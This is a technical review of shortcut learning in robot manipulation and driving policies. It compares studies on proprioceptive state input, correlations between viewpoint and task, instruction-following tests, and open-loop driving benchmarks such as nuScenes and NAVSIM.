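In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue for removing the state input altogether. They fine-tuned π0 to put a pen into a pen holder, using demonstrations all recorded with the table at 80 cm, then changed the table's height.

| Treatment of the state | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
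| Shifted by hand to match the table | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Random noise of up to 5 cm added to the height | 30/30 | 24/30 | 11/30 |
| Removed | 30/30 | 30/30 | 17/30 |
| Removed, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |

Shifting the state by hand is the most informative of these tests because it changes only the suspect input. The images still came from the lower or higher table, but the policy's success rate rose from 0% to 100%, so the absolute height reading was enough to cause the failure. All five versions had perfect scores at 80 cm, the training height, so a test there could not have revealed the problem.

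Across the tasks Zhao and colleagues tested, removing the state raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% after horizontal shifts. The horizontal tests included folding a shirt (18% to 83%) and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator (12% to 78%). The researchers deliberately kept the training positions within a narrow range, so these figures show how badly state can mislead a policy trained on uniform data rather than its effect in a typical dataset. Without state, the policies were sensitive to background changes, and a two-armed robot sometimes moved the arm it was not using.

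### A policy that fails without state

The strongest evidence against removing the state comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let It Be Simple*. They removed it from a small vision-language-action model on LIBERO's four groups of tasks, with 500 episodes per group. Success fell from 96.4% to 33.8% on the Spatial tasks, from 99.6% to 18.2% on Object, from 96.8% to 44.0% on Goal and from 85.2% to 2.0% on Long, the group with the longest tasks.

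The two policies were about equally accurate on recorded demonstrations, where the policy without state had 0.93 to 1.03 times the error of the full policy. As with the copycat problem, open-loop error did not predict closed-loop performance, but here the policy with the suspect input was the one that worked.

One possible explanation was that the policy without state had drifted into situations that no policy could recover from. Chen and colleagues tested this on the Object tasks by saving the simulator's exact state just before a grasp and at the grasp, then letting each policy continue from each saved state. Each percentage comes from 36 continuations.

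| Source of the snapshot | Full policy continues | Policy without state continues |
|---|---|---|
| Successful run of the full policy, before the grasp | 100.0% | 38.9% |
| Successful run of the full policy, at the grasp | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Failed run without state, before the grasp | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| Failed run without state, at the grasp | 91.7% | 5.6% |

The full policy succeeded from nearly all of the situations, so they were recoverable. The policy without state often failed even from the full policy's good positions. Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the images already contain most of the information about the arm's pose, but that explicit readings make it easier to learn a rule that still works away from the demonstrated path.

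Other LIBERO results are much less dramatic. The next table averages success over the four groups of tasks.

| Study | Model | With state (%) | Without state (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | π0 | 93.8 | 94.5 |
| Li and colleagues | π0, with state set to zero | 94.2 | 90.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Small model, about 109 million active parameters | 94.5 | 24.5 |

The small model uses only four layers of its pretrained image encoder. A larger model may be better at working out the arm's pose from images, which would reconcile the three results, but none of these experiments tests that explanation.

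LIBERO is also a poor benchmark for detecting harm from state input. When Chen and colleagues removed the image input instead, the policy still succeeded in 96.0% of the Object episodes. They point out that these tasks change the target object but keep the layout fixed, so the robot's state and the task context are enough to solve them, and a policy that had memorised where to reach would score well.

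### Five ways to supply the state

Results are less extreme on a more varied benchmark. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained versions of π0.5 in simulated kitchens with varied scenes, objects and starting configurations. They kept the images, data and actions the same and changed only how the state entered the network. In one version, they included the state in the text prompt. In others, they fed it to the vision-language model, to the part that generates actions, or through an additional network.

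On 45 short tasks, the policy without state succeeded in 54.6% of runs, and the five versions with state succeeded in 55.7% to 57.7%. Putting the state in the text prompt gave the largest gain, 3.1 points, and the only one whose 95% interval excluded zero (0.2 to 6.1). The best method varied with the task. The text prompt added 7.0 points on picking and placing objects, while passing the state to the vision-language model added 6.1 points on doors and drawers but lowered success by 1.2 points on knobs and switches.

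They also tested a history of states, which carries much of the same information as past actions. On 20 longer tasks, passing eight frames of state directly to the action generator raised success from 28.2% to 39.0%. Filling the same eight slots with copies of the current state gave only 30.8%, so most of the gain came from seeing how the state had changed. On the short tasks, much longer histories lowered success, especially on tasks with knobs and switches. Most of these results come from a single training run in simulation, but they show that a policy can benefit from information about its recent motion when the demonstrations are varied.

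### When state helps and when it misleads

Whether state helps depends on how the policy expresses its actions, what its cameras can see and how much the demonstrations vary.

#### Action representation

Removing the state helps little if the actions are tied to absolute positions. In the pen task, Zhao, Lu and colleagues trained policies without state, each to output one of four kinds of action. All of them succeeded every time in the training set-up. Policies that output gripper movements relative to the current pose succeeded 98% of the time at new table heights and 58% of the time after horizontal shifts. Policies that output absolute gripper poses, absolute joint angles or relative joint angles never succeeded in either test.

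If a policy learns absolute poses with the table at 80 cm, it sends the gripper back to the old height when the table is raised. Relative joint angles also fail, because the arm bends differently to reach the same place above the raised table, and the same change in joint angles then moves the gripper in a different direction.

State can also be relative. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, tested a robot that moves on rails behind a shop's shelves and sets fallen bottles upright. Its starting point varies, so they subtracted the rail position at the start of each episode from every later one:

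s′ₜ = sₜ − s₀.

Measuring rail position from the start of the episode preserves how far the robot has moved but removes where it started. The robot succeeded in 2.5% of trials with absolute rail positions for both state and actions, 20% with the state removed and actions measured from the current position, and 37.5% with both state and actions measured from the start of the episode. Because the state and actions changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects, but it shows that removing the state is not the only alternative to using absolute readings.

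#### Camera coverage

A policy without state input has to get all the information it needs from its cameras. With only an overhead camera, the pen policy succeeded in 22% of trials at new table heights and 13% after horizontal shifts. Adding an ordinary wrist camera raised these rates to 87% and 27%, and using two wide-angle wrist cameras instead raised them to 98% and 58%. When Zhao, Lu and colleagues removed the overhead camera, the policy succeeded in every trial. The wrist cameras move with the gripper, so their view of the pen is much the same at any table height, while the overhead view changes.

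If the camera moves, state can be a more reliable input than images. *Adapt3R* (2025) converts camera images into a three-dimensional point cloud centred on the gripper. When the camera was in its original position, its diffusion policy succeeded in about 90% of LIBERO runs with or without state. After a large change in the camera's position, the policy succeeded in 78% of runs with state and 40% without.

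#### Variation in the demonstrations

If every demonstration starts from the same pose, or the starting pose depends on where the object is, a policy can use the robot's state to decide where to reach. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (Jung and Park, 2026) reports this in a simulated humanoid that had to pick up an apple with the nearer hand. An earlier dataset had two starting poses, each paired with a target. From one starting pose, the robot kept favouring its right hand even when the apple was on the left. Swapping the values of a few arm joints between two starting poses could switch which hand it favoured. The swap also changed how the arm looked to the cameras, so it does not isolate the effect of the state input.

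Recording eight starting poses, each with the apple on both sides, made the policy much more robust, although the dataset was about the same size (304 episodes versus 306). Adding demonstrations near one weak pose raised success there from 30% to 75%.

The variation in the demonstrations has to cover the conditions the robot will meet. Zhao, Lu and colleagues collected pen demonstrations at table heights from 75 to 84 cm, but the policy that received the robot's state succeeded in only 12% of trials at 72 and 90 cm, outside that range.

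Hiding the state in some training examples is easier than collecting more data, but its benefit varies widely. In *SLA* (2026), a vision-language-action model averaged 38.1% on 50 simulated two-armed tasks when training never hid the state, 79.2% when training hid it a quarter of the time, 53.9% for half the time, 61.9% for three-quarters and 56.7% when training always hid it. Because the scores rose and fell unevenly, the best rate may not carry over to another dataset. In *La-JEPA* (2026), which hid the state in 10% of examples, training without hiding it lowered the score by only one percentage point on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered cameras, layouts and starting poses.

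## How are shortcuts in camera views, backgrounds and instructions found?

An action-only model receives no images or instructions, so it cannot detect a camera view that reveals the task. A first check is to measure how closely views and tasks are paired in the recordings.

### Narrow sub-datasets that barely overlap

Large robot datasets are prone to such pairings because they combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own robot, room and tasks. Xing and colleagues examined 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot episodes. Using pretrained networks, they converted the first image of each episode into a vector of length 1, and did the same for the instructions. They defined the similarity of two vectors x and y as

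s(x, y) = exp(−t · ‖x − y‖²),

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the vectors move apart. With a large t, only near-duplicates count as similar. They then computed two measures:

- **Diversity** of a sub-dataset = 1 / (average similarity of two episodes drawn from it).
- **Disparity** between sub-datasets = 1 / (average similarity of two episodes drawn from different sub-datasets).

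Diversity is roughly the number of distinct scenes in a sub-dataset. If a sub-dataset has k equally common scenes that look nothing alike, two random episodes share a scene with probability 1/k, so the average similarity is about 1/k and the diversity is about k.

By this measure, every sub-dataset was far less diverse than the image and image-text datasets that Xing and colleagues used for comparison. Even DROID, a robot dataset built for variety, was less diverse by several orders of magnitude. Most sub-datasets contained fewer than ten different instructions.

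The sub-datasets also overlapped little. Almost all of them show indoor tabletops, so their images are never very different, but close matches between sub-datasets are rare. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one sub-dataset, and only 3.7% of sub-dataset pairs shared any task.

Narrow, separate sub-datasets make a shortcut likely, but the harm depends on which factors vary together. In the Language Table sub-dataset, the lighting changes occasionally but is unrelated to the task. In Berkeley AutoLab UR5, people moved around in the background while the tasks also changed, so the background partly predicts the task. In CMU Stretch, each scene has its own tasks. The diversity and disparity scores alone do not distinguish these cases, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not identify which correlations a policy trained on the whole collection relies on.

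### How much does the viewpoint reveal?

To connect these measures to shortcuts, Xing and colleagues analysed a simple case in which the cause u is the object's position and the irrelevant factor v is the viewpoint. Two sub-datasets of equal size share no positions or viewpoints, and within each of them position and viewpoint are independent.

Seeing the viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset an episode came from, and nothing more. The mutual information I(u, v) is therefore exactly 1 bit. Xing and colleagues divide it by the average entropy of the two factors:

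2 · I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets: one for position and one for viewpoint in each. The formula follows because each factor's total entropy is its average within the two sub-datasets plus 1 bit for the choice between them, so H(u) + H(v) = C/2 + 2.

Eight equally likely positions have an entropy of 3 bits, and a single viewpoint has an entropy of 0.

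| Positions in each sub-dataset | Viewpoints in each sub-dataset | C | Normalised information | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 0.25 | 1 |

More variety lowers the normalised score, but the last column stays the same. Even with eight viewpoints in each sub-dataset, the viewpoint rules out half of the 16 positions. A policy may find it harder to learn which eight viewpoints belong together, but it can still use the shortcut.

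To remove the shortcut, the sub-datasets have to overlap, but how often each position and viewpoint appears matters too. The upper bound that Xing and colleagues give on the normalised information is therefore too optimistic, because it falls to zero when both sub-datasets contain all the same positions and viewpoints. Suppose both sub-datasets contain a cup and a bowl, each filmed from the left and the right. One shows the cup in 90% of its episodes and uses the left camera in 90%, while in the other both figures are 10%. The bound is zero, but the viewpoint still carries 0.32 bits of information about the object. The link disappears only if at least one of the two factors has the same frequencies in both sub-datasets.

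A more direct check is to ask how well the image predicts the instruction. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *LangForce* (2026) both use the bound

I(ℓ; a | o) ≤ H(ℓ | o),

where ℓ is the instruction, a the action and o the image. If an image almost determines its instruction, reading the instruction can hardly improve the prediction of the action. For example, suppose that 95% of the episodes in one kitchen ask the robot to open the drawer and 5% ask it to close the drawer. The remaining uncertainty about the instruction is 0.29 bits, so a policy that never reads it has a loss at most 0.29 bits higher. One can estimate this quantity by training a classifier to predict the instruction from the first image and measuring its loss on held-out episodes.

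*LangForce* concludes that such data prevents a model from learning to use the instruction beyond what the image already reveals. However, the bound shows only that training does little to encourage such learning. SmolVLA is a counterexample to the conclusion because it followed the instruction in the two-viewpoint experiment by Gerigk and colleagues.

### Do more varied recordings remove the shortcut?

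Policies trained on Open X-Embodiment confuse tasks from its different sub-datasets. When Xing and colleagues asked three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel in the simulator SIMPLER, all three tried to pick up a can of coke, a task found only in a different sub-dataset.

One suspected reason that policies follow the scene rather than the instructions is that images differ greatly between sub-datasets, while the instructions are worded alike. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, doubling the distance between the two groups of viewpoints doubles the initial gradient on the viewpoint's weight, so the model learns to use the viewpoint sooner.

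Researchers tested the role of variety in LIBERO. The robot had to move a bowl from one of ten starting places to a plate. In the training data, half of the starting places appeared only from one range of viewpoints and half only from another. At test time, they swapped the ranges, and people watched the videos and scored each run 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 0 for none.

Widening the two ranges of viewpoints, or moving them closer together, reduced the shortcut in all three trained models. More bowl positions helped the two models that received instructions but not the third, a diffusion policy without language input.

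More varied viewpoints did harm when they were tied to the task. Raising the number of viewpoints from two to ten, with one for each task, lowered the success of MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, to zero on new pairings of viewpoint and task. The viewpoint then carried log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information about the task, up from 1.

#### Bridge data and edited images

Xing and colleagues then tried to repair a physical robot's dataset from which π0 had learned to rely on the viewpoint when choosing between two objects. In one attempt, they recorded "bridge" demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints. In another, they used ZeroNVS, an image-generation model, to render each recording from the other viewpoint.

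| Training data | Shortcut score | Success on swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| With generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The bridge demonstrations stopped the policy from using the correlation between viewpoint and object, even though the first two objects still appeared from only one viewpoint each. Any statistic that measures this correlation in the dataset would therefore still have shown it. If the three objects have equal shares of the data, the mutual information between viewpoint and object is still two thirds of a bit.

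When each object appears in only one setting, researchers can also edit the objects in the images. Xing and colleagues cut the target object out of each image, filled in the background and pasted in an object from the other setting. They then put the original object back elsewhere in the scene as a distractor. The edits lowered the shortcut score, which without them was 1.0 in SIMPLER and 0.8 on a physical robot that had learned to move a banana in one setting and a watermelon in another.

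The experiments are small, with 20 demonstrations per setting on the physical robot and ten trials per test condition. Xing and colleagues have not shown that editing works on a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment, where the cost and the flaws in generated images would matter more.

### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

Measures of variety require someone to choose which features to compare. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the policy's successes and failures.

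They use influence functions, a statistical method that estimates how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. The calculation uses the model's gradients, so it doesn't require retraining. For a recorded step (s, a) and a step (s′, a′) from the policy's own run, the influence Ψ is the estimated change in the log-probability of choosing a′. The score of a demonstration ξ is then

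score(ξ) = average over runs of (R/H) · Σ Σ Ψ((s′, a′), (s, a)),

where R is 1 for a successful run and −1 for a failure, H is the number of steps, and the sums cover every step of the run and of the demonstration. A demonstration gets a low score if it made the actions in failed runs more likely. Engineers can remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores and train again.

Agia and colleagues tested this on a shortcut they had built into a dataset. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both motions, but the horizontal pulls mostly had a white background. In tests with a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and that book fell. The policy succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%).

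Using 25 runs, the method gave low scores to horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Training without the lowest-scoring demonstrations raised success to 84%. The tests all used a white background, so they do not show how the new policy behaves in front of a dark one.

Two other ways of selecting demonstrations did not find the cause. Demo-SCORE trains a classifier to distinguish the situations in successful runs from those in failed ones. Failed runs tended to contain a stacked book, so the classifier associated the book with failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that selecting demonstrations with such a classifier would strengthen the correlation. The dataset included some vertical pulls in front of a white background, and a policy needs these examples to learn that the background doesn't matter. DemInf uses only the recordings and ranks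 predictable demonstrations higher. It ranked the more uniform horizontal pulls higher and hardly improved the policy.

CUPID needs a robot or simulator and a success label for every run, so it is not an offline method. In simulation, its ranking of demonstrations stabilized after 25 to 50 runs on two simpler tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. Scoring the demonstrations takes about as much computation as training the policy. CUPID also doesn't name the shortcut feature, so someone still has to look at the lowest-ranked demonstrations and notice the white background.

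### Testing combinations that the recordings lack

If engineers suspect that a feature is a shortcut, they can separate it from the task and see which one the policy follows. For background objects, the simplest test is to remove them. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, a simulated two-armed robot learned to pass a red cube from one hand to the other while six irrelevant cubes lay on the table. When the researchers removed the irrelevant cubes, the robot's performance fell drastically.

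#### Removing or replacing the instruction

The corresponding test for language is to delete the instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Vision Overrides Language* with three vision-language-action models trained on LIBERO. They also built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that pairs the familiar scenes with instructions for different tasks that are possible in them. The table gives success rates in percent.

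| Model | Original instruction | No instruction | New instruction: requested task | New instruction: original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

When given a new instruction, all three models completed the original task far more often than the requested one. Without an instruction, success depended on whether the scene was enough to identify the task. No model succeeded in more than 10.2% of runs in LIBERO's Goal group, where all ten tasks share one scene, but OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 98.2% of runs in the Object group.

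A policy can also fail a new task because it lacks the skill, rather than because it relies on a shortcut. To separate the two explanations, Fang and colleagues removed the object used in the original task. In one group of LIBERO-CF tasks, average success on the requested task rose from 20% to 40%. The familiar object had evidently caused some of the failures, but most attempts still failed without it.

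Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, kept the instruction the same and changed the image. They trained a policy on short movements such as "lower the object", then checked whether it moved in the direction the instruction named. It did so in 98% of cases with the matching image, 63% with no image, and 66% with an unrelated image of the same scene. With an image from a movement in the opposite direction, the figure fell to 35%. Choosing between the two directions at random would give 50%, so the image was steering the policy away from the instruction. The test covers one model, with 100 cases per condition.

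#### The action margin

These tests require running the policy, or at least judging its movements. Gerigk and colleagues proposed a measure that needs only recorded images and access to the network. In their data, task A always comes with viewpoint A, and task B with viewpoint B. They feed the policy the first image of each demonstration with its instruction, then average the internal features it uses to produce actions, which gives one reference point for each task and viewpoint pairing in the data.

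They then give the policy a crossed pairing, such as instruction A with viewpoint B, and record the features h. Let c_task be the reference point with the same instruction, and c_cue the one with the same viewpoint. The action margin is

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

The margin runs from −1, where the features match the instructed task, to 1, where they match the task associated with the viewpoint. If the reference points are 4 units apart and h is 3 from c_task and 1 from c_cue, the margin is 0.5, so the policy will probably follow the viewpoint.

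Across seven models and three sizes of viewpoint change, the margin correlated strongly with how often the policies took the shortcut in simulation (Kendall's rank correlation 0.83). The margin could therefore help engineers choose between models before running any on a robot. However, someone has to name the suspect cue and supply both halves of the pairing, and the experiments covered only two tasks at a time.

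A policy can also fail without using the shortcut. With the largest change of viewpoint, SmolVLA never attempted the wrong task but completed the right one in only 10% of runs.

Gerigk and colleagues blocked parts of the network's attention and found that the images push the features towards the task associated with the viewpoint in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction corrects this in later layers, but the correction is weak or absent in models that take the shortcut.

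Their remedy, task scrubbing, trains a classifier to recognise the task from the visual features while training the visual part of the network to make that classifier fail. With the largest viewpoint change, π0's shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0% and its success on crossed pairings rose from 0% to 48%. For π0.5, the policy from one of three training runs still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. Probes could still identify the task from the images after scrubbing, so the policies still encoded the cue but relied on it less.

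*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) also changes the policy's features rather than its data. It reports that its method loses less performance than comparable methods when the camera, lighting or background changes.

### Does the scene override the instruction, or the other way round?

By contrast, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that the instruction calls up a familiar movement, which the policy performs whether or not it suits the scene. They changed LIBERO's scenes and instructions in 381 runs of π0.5 and labelled what the robot did. In 69% of the runs it carried out a familiar behaviour, usually from the original task but sometimes from another, unrequested task in the demonstrations. Its movement became incoherent in only 4% of the runs.

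The policy was still using its cameras. When Chen and colleagues moved the target by 10 cm, the robot followed it. When they swapped the target with another object, the robot often went to the target's old position. In nine runs, they swapped the objects and then shifted the one now in the target's old position. Each time, the robot tracked the shifted object and accurately aimed its grasp at that object instead of the target.

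Both findings can hold because LIBERO's demonstrations contain both shortcuts. Outside the Goal group, the scene almost always identifies the task, and so does the instruction:

H(task | scene) ≈ 0 and H(task | instruction) ≈ 0.

The demonstrations of any one task also follow nearly the same path. A policy can therefore fit them by memorizing the path that goes with the scene or the instruction, or by finding the named object in the image. Deleting the instruction shows that a policy can act on the scene alone, but not whether it follows the scene or the instruction when they disagree.

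In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) designed tests to separate the three. They recorded where the gripper first closed in two situations.

| What the policy relies on | Requested object moved, same instruction | Different object requested, same scene |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Old place | Place of the scene's original target |
| Instruction | Old place | Place where the requested object stood in its own demonstrations |
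| Named object in the image | New place | Requested object's current place |

Moving the object can't show whether a model relies on the scene or the instruction, because both shortcuts lead to the object's old place. Five of the six models went there almost every time, and π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs. Requesting a different object separated the two shortcuts. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA followed the scene, while π0 and its variant π0-FAST followed the instruction, as π0.5 usually did.

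The choice of model therefore explains part of the disagreement, but π0.5 behaved differently in the two studies. Given a new instruction, it mostly completed the scene's original task in Fang and colleagues' LIBERO-CF benchmark, but mostly went to the requested object's usual place in Zhang and colleagues' test. This may be because many LIBERO-CF instructions name objects that appeared only in the background of the fine-tuning data or were absent from it. The model would have learned no usual place to go for these objects, so it may rely on the scene instead. Neither study tests this explanation.

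#### A remedy for one shortcut can strengthen the other

Zhang and colleagues also examined how the instruction reaches π0.5's actions, which it can do directly or through image features that combine the object's name with its location. In 200 runs with a moved target, the robot reached the target 29 times by a strict count. This fell to 0 when they blocked the image route and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route. The policy could locate the object, but the direct route usually sent the arm to the target's old location. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the robot reached the target in 199 of 200 runs, so testing only those scenes would not have revealed the conflict.

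This matters for remedies that make a policy pay more attention to language. Fang and colleagues compare the action predicted with the instruction, a_with, to the one predicted without it, a_without, and exaggerate the difference:

a = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without),

where ω = 1 gives the original policy and a larger ω strengthens the instruction. Using a separately trained model for the prediction without language, this raised π0.5's success on LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 21.7%.

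When Zhang and colleagues applied the version that needs no extra training to scenes with moved objects, π0.5 reached the alphabet soup in 5 of 50 runs, down from 21. In most of the other runs it went to the butter, which was now where the soup had been. Strengthening the whole instruction also strengthened the shortcut. Their own method strengthens only the route through the image and suppresses the direct one. It raised success in LIBERO's Object scenes with moved targets from 16.6% to 40.8% without any training.

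#### Same instruction, different action

Chen and colleagues changed the training data instead. They added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different action because the scene is different, so a policy cannot choose the right action from the instruction alone or by repeating a memorised path. In LIBERO, they mirrored or shifted a scene, altered the movement to match, replayed it, and kept the runs that succeeded. Training on each demonstration together with its altered version raised π0.5's average success with swapped objects from 36% to 59%. On a physical robot arm, with 400 demonstrations for each policy, success at new positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40.

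The policy must be able to determine the required action from the image. An early attempt mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%, apparently because the policy could not distinguish the two versions. Mirroring from left to right, or adding a shift, restored the success rate.

### Recording what the expert attended to

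All these tests need someone to suspect a feature or to run the policy. The demonstrator can supply some of the missing knowledge during recording, since people usually look at what they are responding to. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, tracked the eyes of people playing Atari games and driving in CARLA. They turned each person's gaze into a map g of the important parts of the image, and added a term to the cloning loss:

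loss = cloning loss + λ · ‖φ(o) − g‖²,

where φ(o) is a map of where the policy's image network is most active and λ sets the strength of the term. The policy needs no eye tracker once training is over. Its improvement over plain cloning was 179% larger than that of the next best method in the Atari games, and 76% larger in CARLA.

In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), people attach physical markers to the objects that matter and explain in words what they are doing. If a bowl always stands next to the cup during the demonstrations, the robot can use a marker on the cup to learn which of the two to reach for. The robot uses the markers and explanations only in training. People needed less time overall to teach the robot this way.

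The gaze method's guarantee depends on the expert never looking at irrelevant features, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues accept is not always true. If a driver glances at the dashboard while braking, the method would treat the brake light as important. Gaze also shows only where the expert looked, so it cannot reveal whether they were responding to an object's colour or its shape.

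## How should a policy be evaluated once a shortcut is known?

A benchmark can show that a policy doesn't rely on a shortcut only if a model using the shortcut alone scores badly on it. To check this, engineers can train a model on only the suspect feature and test it the same way as the full policy. This shortcut-only baseline resembles the action-only model, but APE picks out individual frames, while the baseline's total score shows how much of the benchmark a policy could pass without observing the scene.

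### Driving without cameras on nuScenes

The best-known case involves nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. Researchers used it in an open-loop test to compare planners that turn camera images into a path for the next three seconds. The main score, the L2 error, was the average distance between the predicted path and the one the human driver took. A second score was how often the predicted path ran into a vehicle or pedestrian.

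*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a planner with no cameras or other external sensors. The planner was a small network with 21 input numbers: the car's position and heading in the last four frames, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The paper added these inputs in stages.

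| Planner | L2 error (m) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Past path only | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Past path and acceleration | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Past path, acceleration and velocity | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| All of these and the command | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| VAD, with cameras and the car's own motion | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The full version's L2 error was about 20% lower than that of VAD, the best camera-based planner in the comparison. VAD had fewer collisions, but only by two or three out of 4,819 test samples. The usual collision check was also crude. It divided the road into half-metre squares, and it registered collisions on about 2% of the human drivers' paths although nobody had hit anything.

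The command contains information about the future, because its value is "turn" whenever the recorded car moves more than 2 m sideways in the next three seconds. The small network had a lower L2 error than VAD even without the command, so this information does not explain the result.

The comparison with UniAD, another camera-based planner, is less fair. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* explains that research groups computed the L2 error in two ways. For a two-second prediction, some took the distance at two seconds, and others averaged the distances at every half second up to then. Distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 m give 0.4 m by the first method and 0.25 m by the second. Zhai and colleagues used the second method for their own network but listed an error of 1.03 m for UniAD, computed by the first. By the second method, UniAD's error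 is 0.69 m, still far above their network's 0.29 m.

Zhai and colleagues called their network an impractical toy and criticized the benchmark. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues then looked for the cause. They removed the past path from the small network's input because a human driver had produced it, and kept the car's velocity, acceleration, heading and command. They also added a measure of how often a predicted path crosses the edge of the road.

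| Planner | Cameras | Car's own motion | L2 error (m) | Collisions (%) | Road-edge crossings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Small network | No | Yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |

When VAD did not receive the car's own motion as input, its L2 error was higher than that of a rule that always drives straight. Li and colleagues attributed this to an unbalanced dataset. The car drives straight in 73.9% of nuScenes, and keeping its speed and direction constant is usually enough. On road-edge crossings, however, VAD and UniAD beat the small network when they also received the car's motion, and driving straight did far worse than any other method. A shortcut can be sufficient on one metric and fail on another,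 so the baseline should be scored on each metric.

To find out how much VAD used its cameras, Li and colleagues replaced all the images with blank ones. VAD could no longer detect any objects, but its L2 error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. The blank images also raised road-edge crossings from 2.47% to 3.71%. Halving the speed reading raised the L2 error to 3.19 m. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because a sensible planner given half the true speed would also plan a shorter path than the recorded one.

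Setting the speed reading to zero made VAD predict that the car would hardly move, which reduced road-edge crossings to 1.23%. A policy that stands still is a useful second baseline for any safety metric.

### Are open-loop tests still useful?

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that open-loop tests are fast and still informative, and that the problem is the test data and the metrics. It divides the nuScenes validation set by command into 5,309 samples of straight driving, 301 left turns and 409 right turns, so the overall average mostly reflects straight driving. UniAD had a lower L2 error than VAD on straight driving (0.98 against 1.19 m), but the two were nearly equal on left turns (1.48 and 1.47 m).

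The split supports the reply, but it has no shortcut-only baseline for the turns, so it cannot show that those samples require cameras. The groups are also small. On left turns, the paper's own planner had a collision rate of 0.22%, which is less than one collision, and UniAD had a rate of 0.55%, which is less than two.

More recent evidence also supports open-loop testing with better metrics. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results on NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. In NAVSIM, the planner commits to a four-second path while the other traffic repeats its recorded movements. The score is

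NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12,

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. Because the first two terms multiply the rest, a crash can wipe out the whole score.

Across eight planners, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. For the older L2 error, the correlation across seven planners was −0.36, where −1 would be perfect because a lower error is better. With so few planners, −0.36 could easily be due to chance. Progress alone predicted closed-loop driving better (0.83) than collision avoidance did (0.45). SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision score, came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, where it drove cautiously and was penalized for going too slowly.

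Eight planners with different networks and sensors are a small sample, and Wang and colleagues point out that a correlation across designs may not hold within one design. A score like NAVSIM's is reasonable for screening policies before a closed-loop test.

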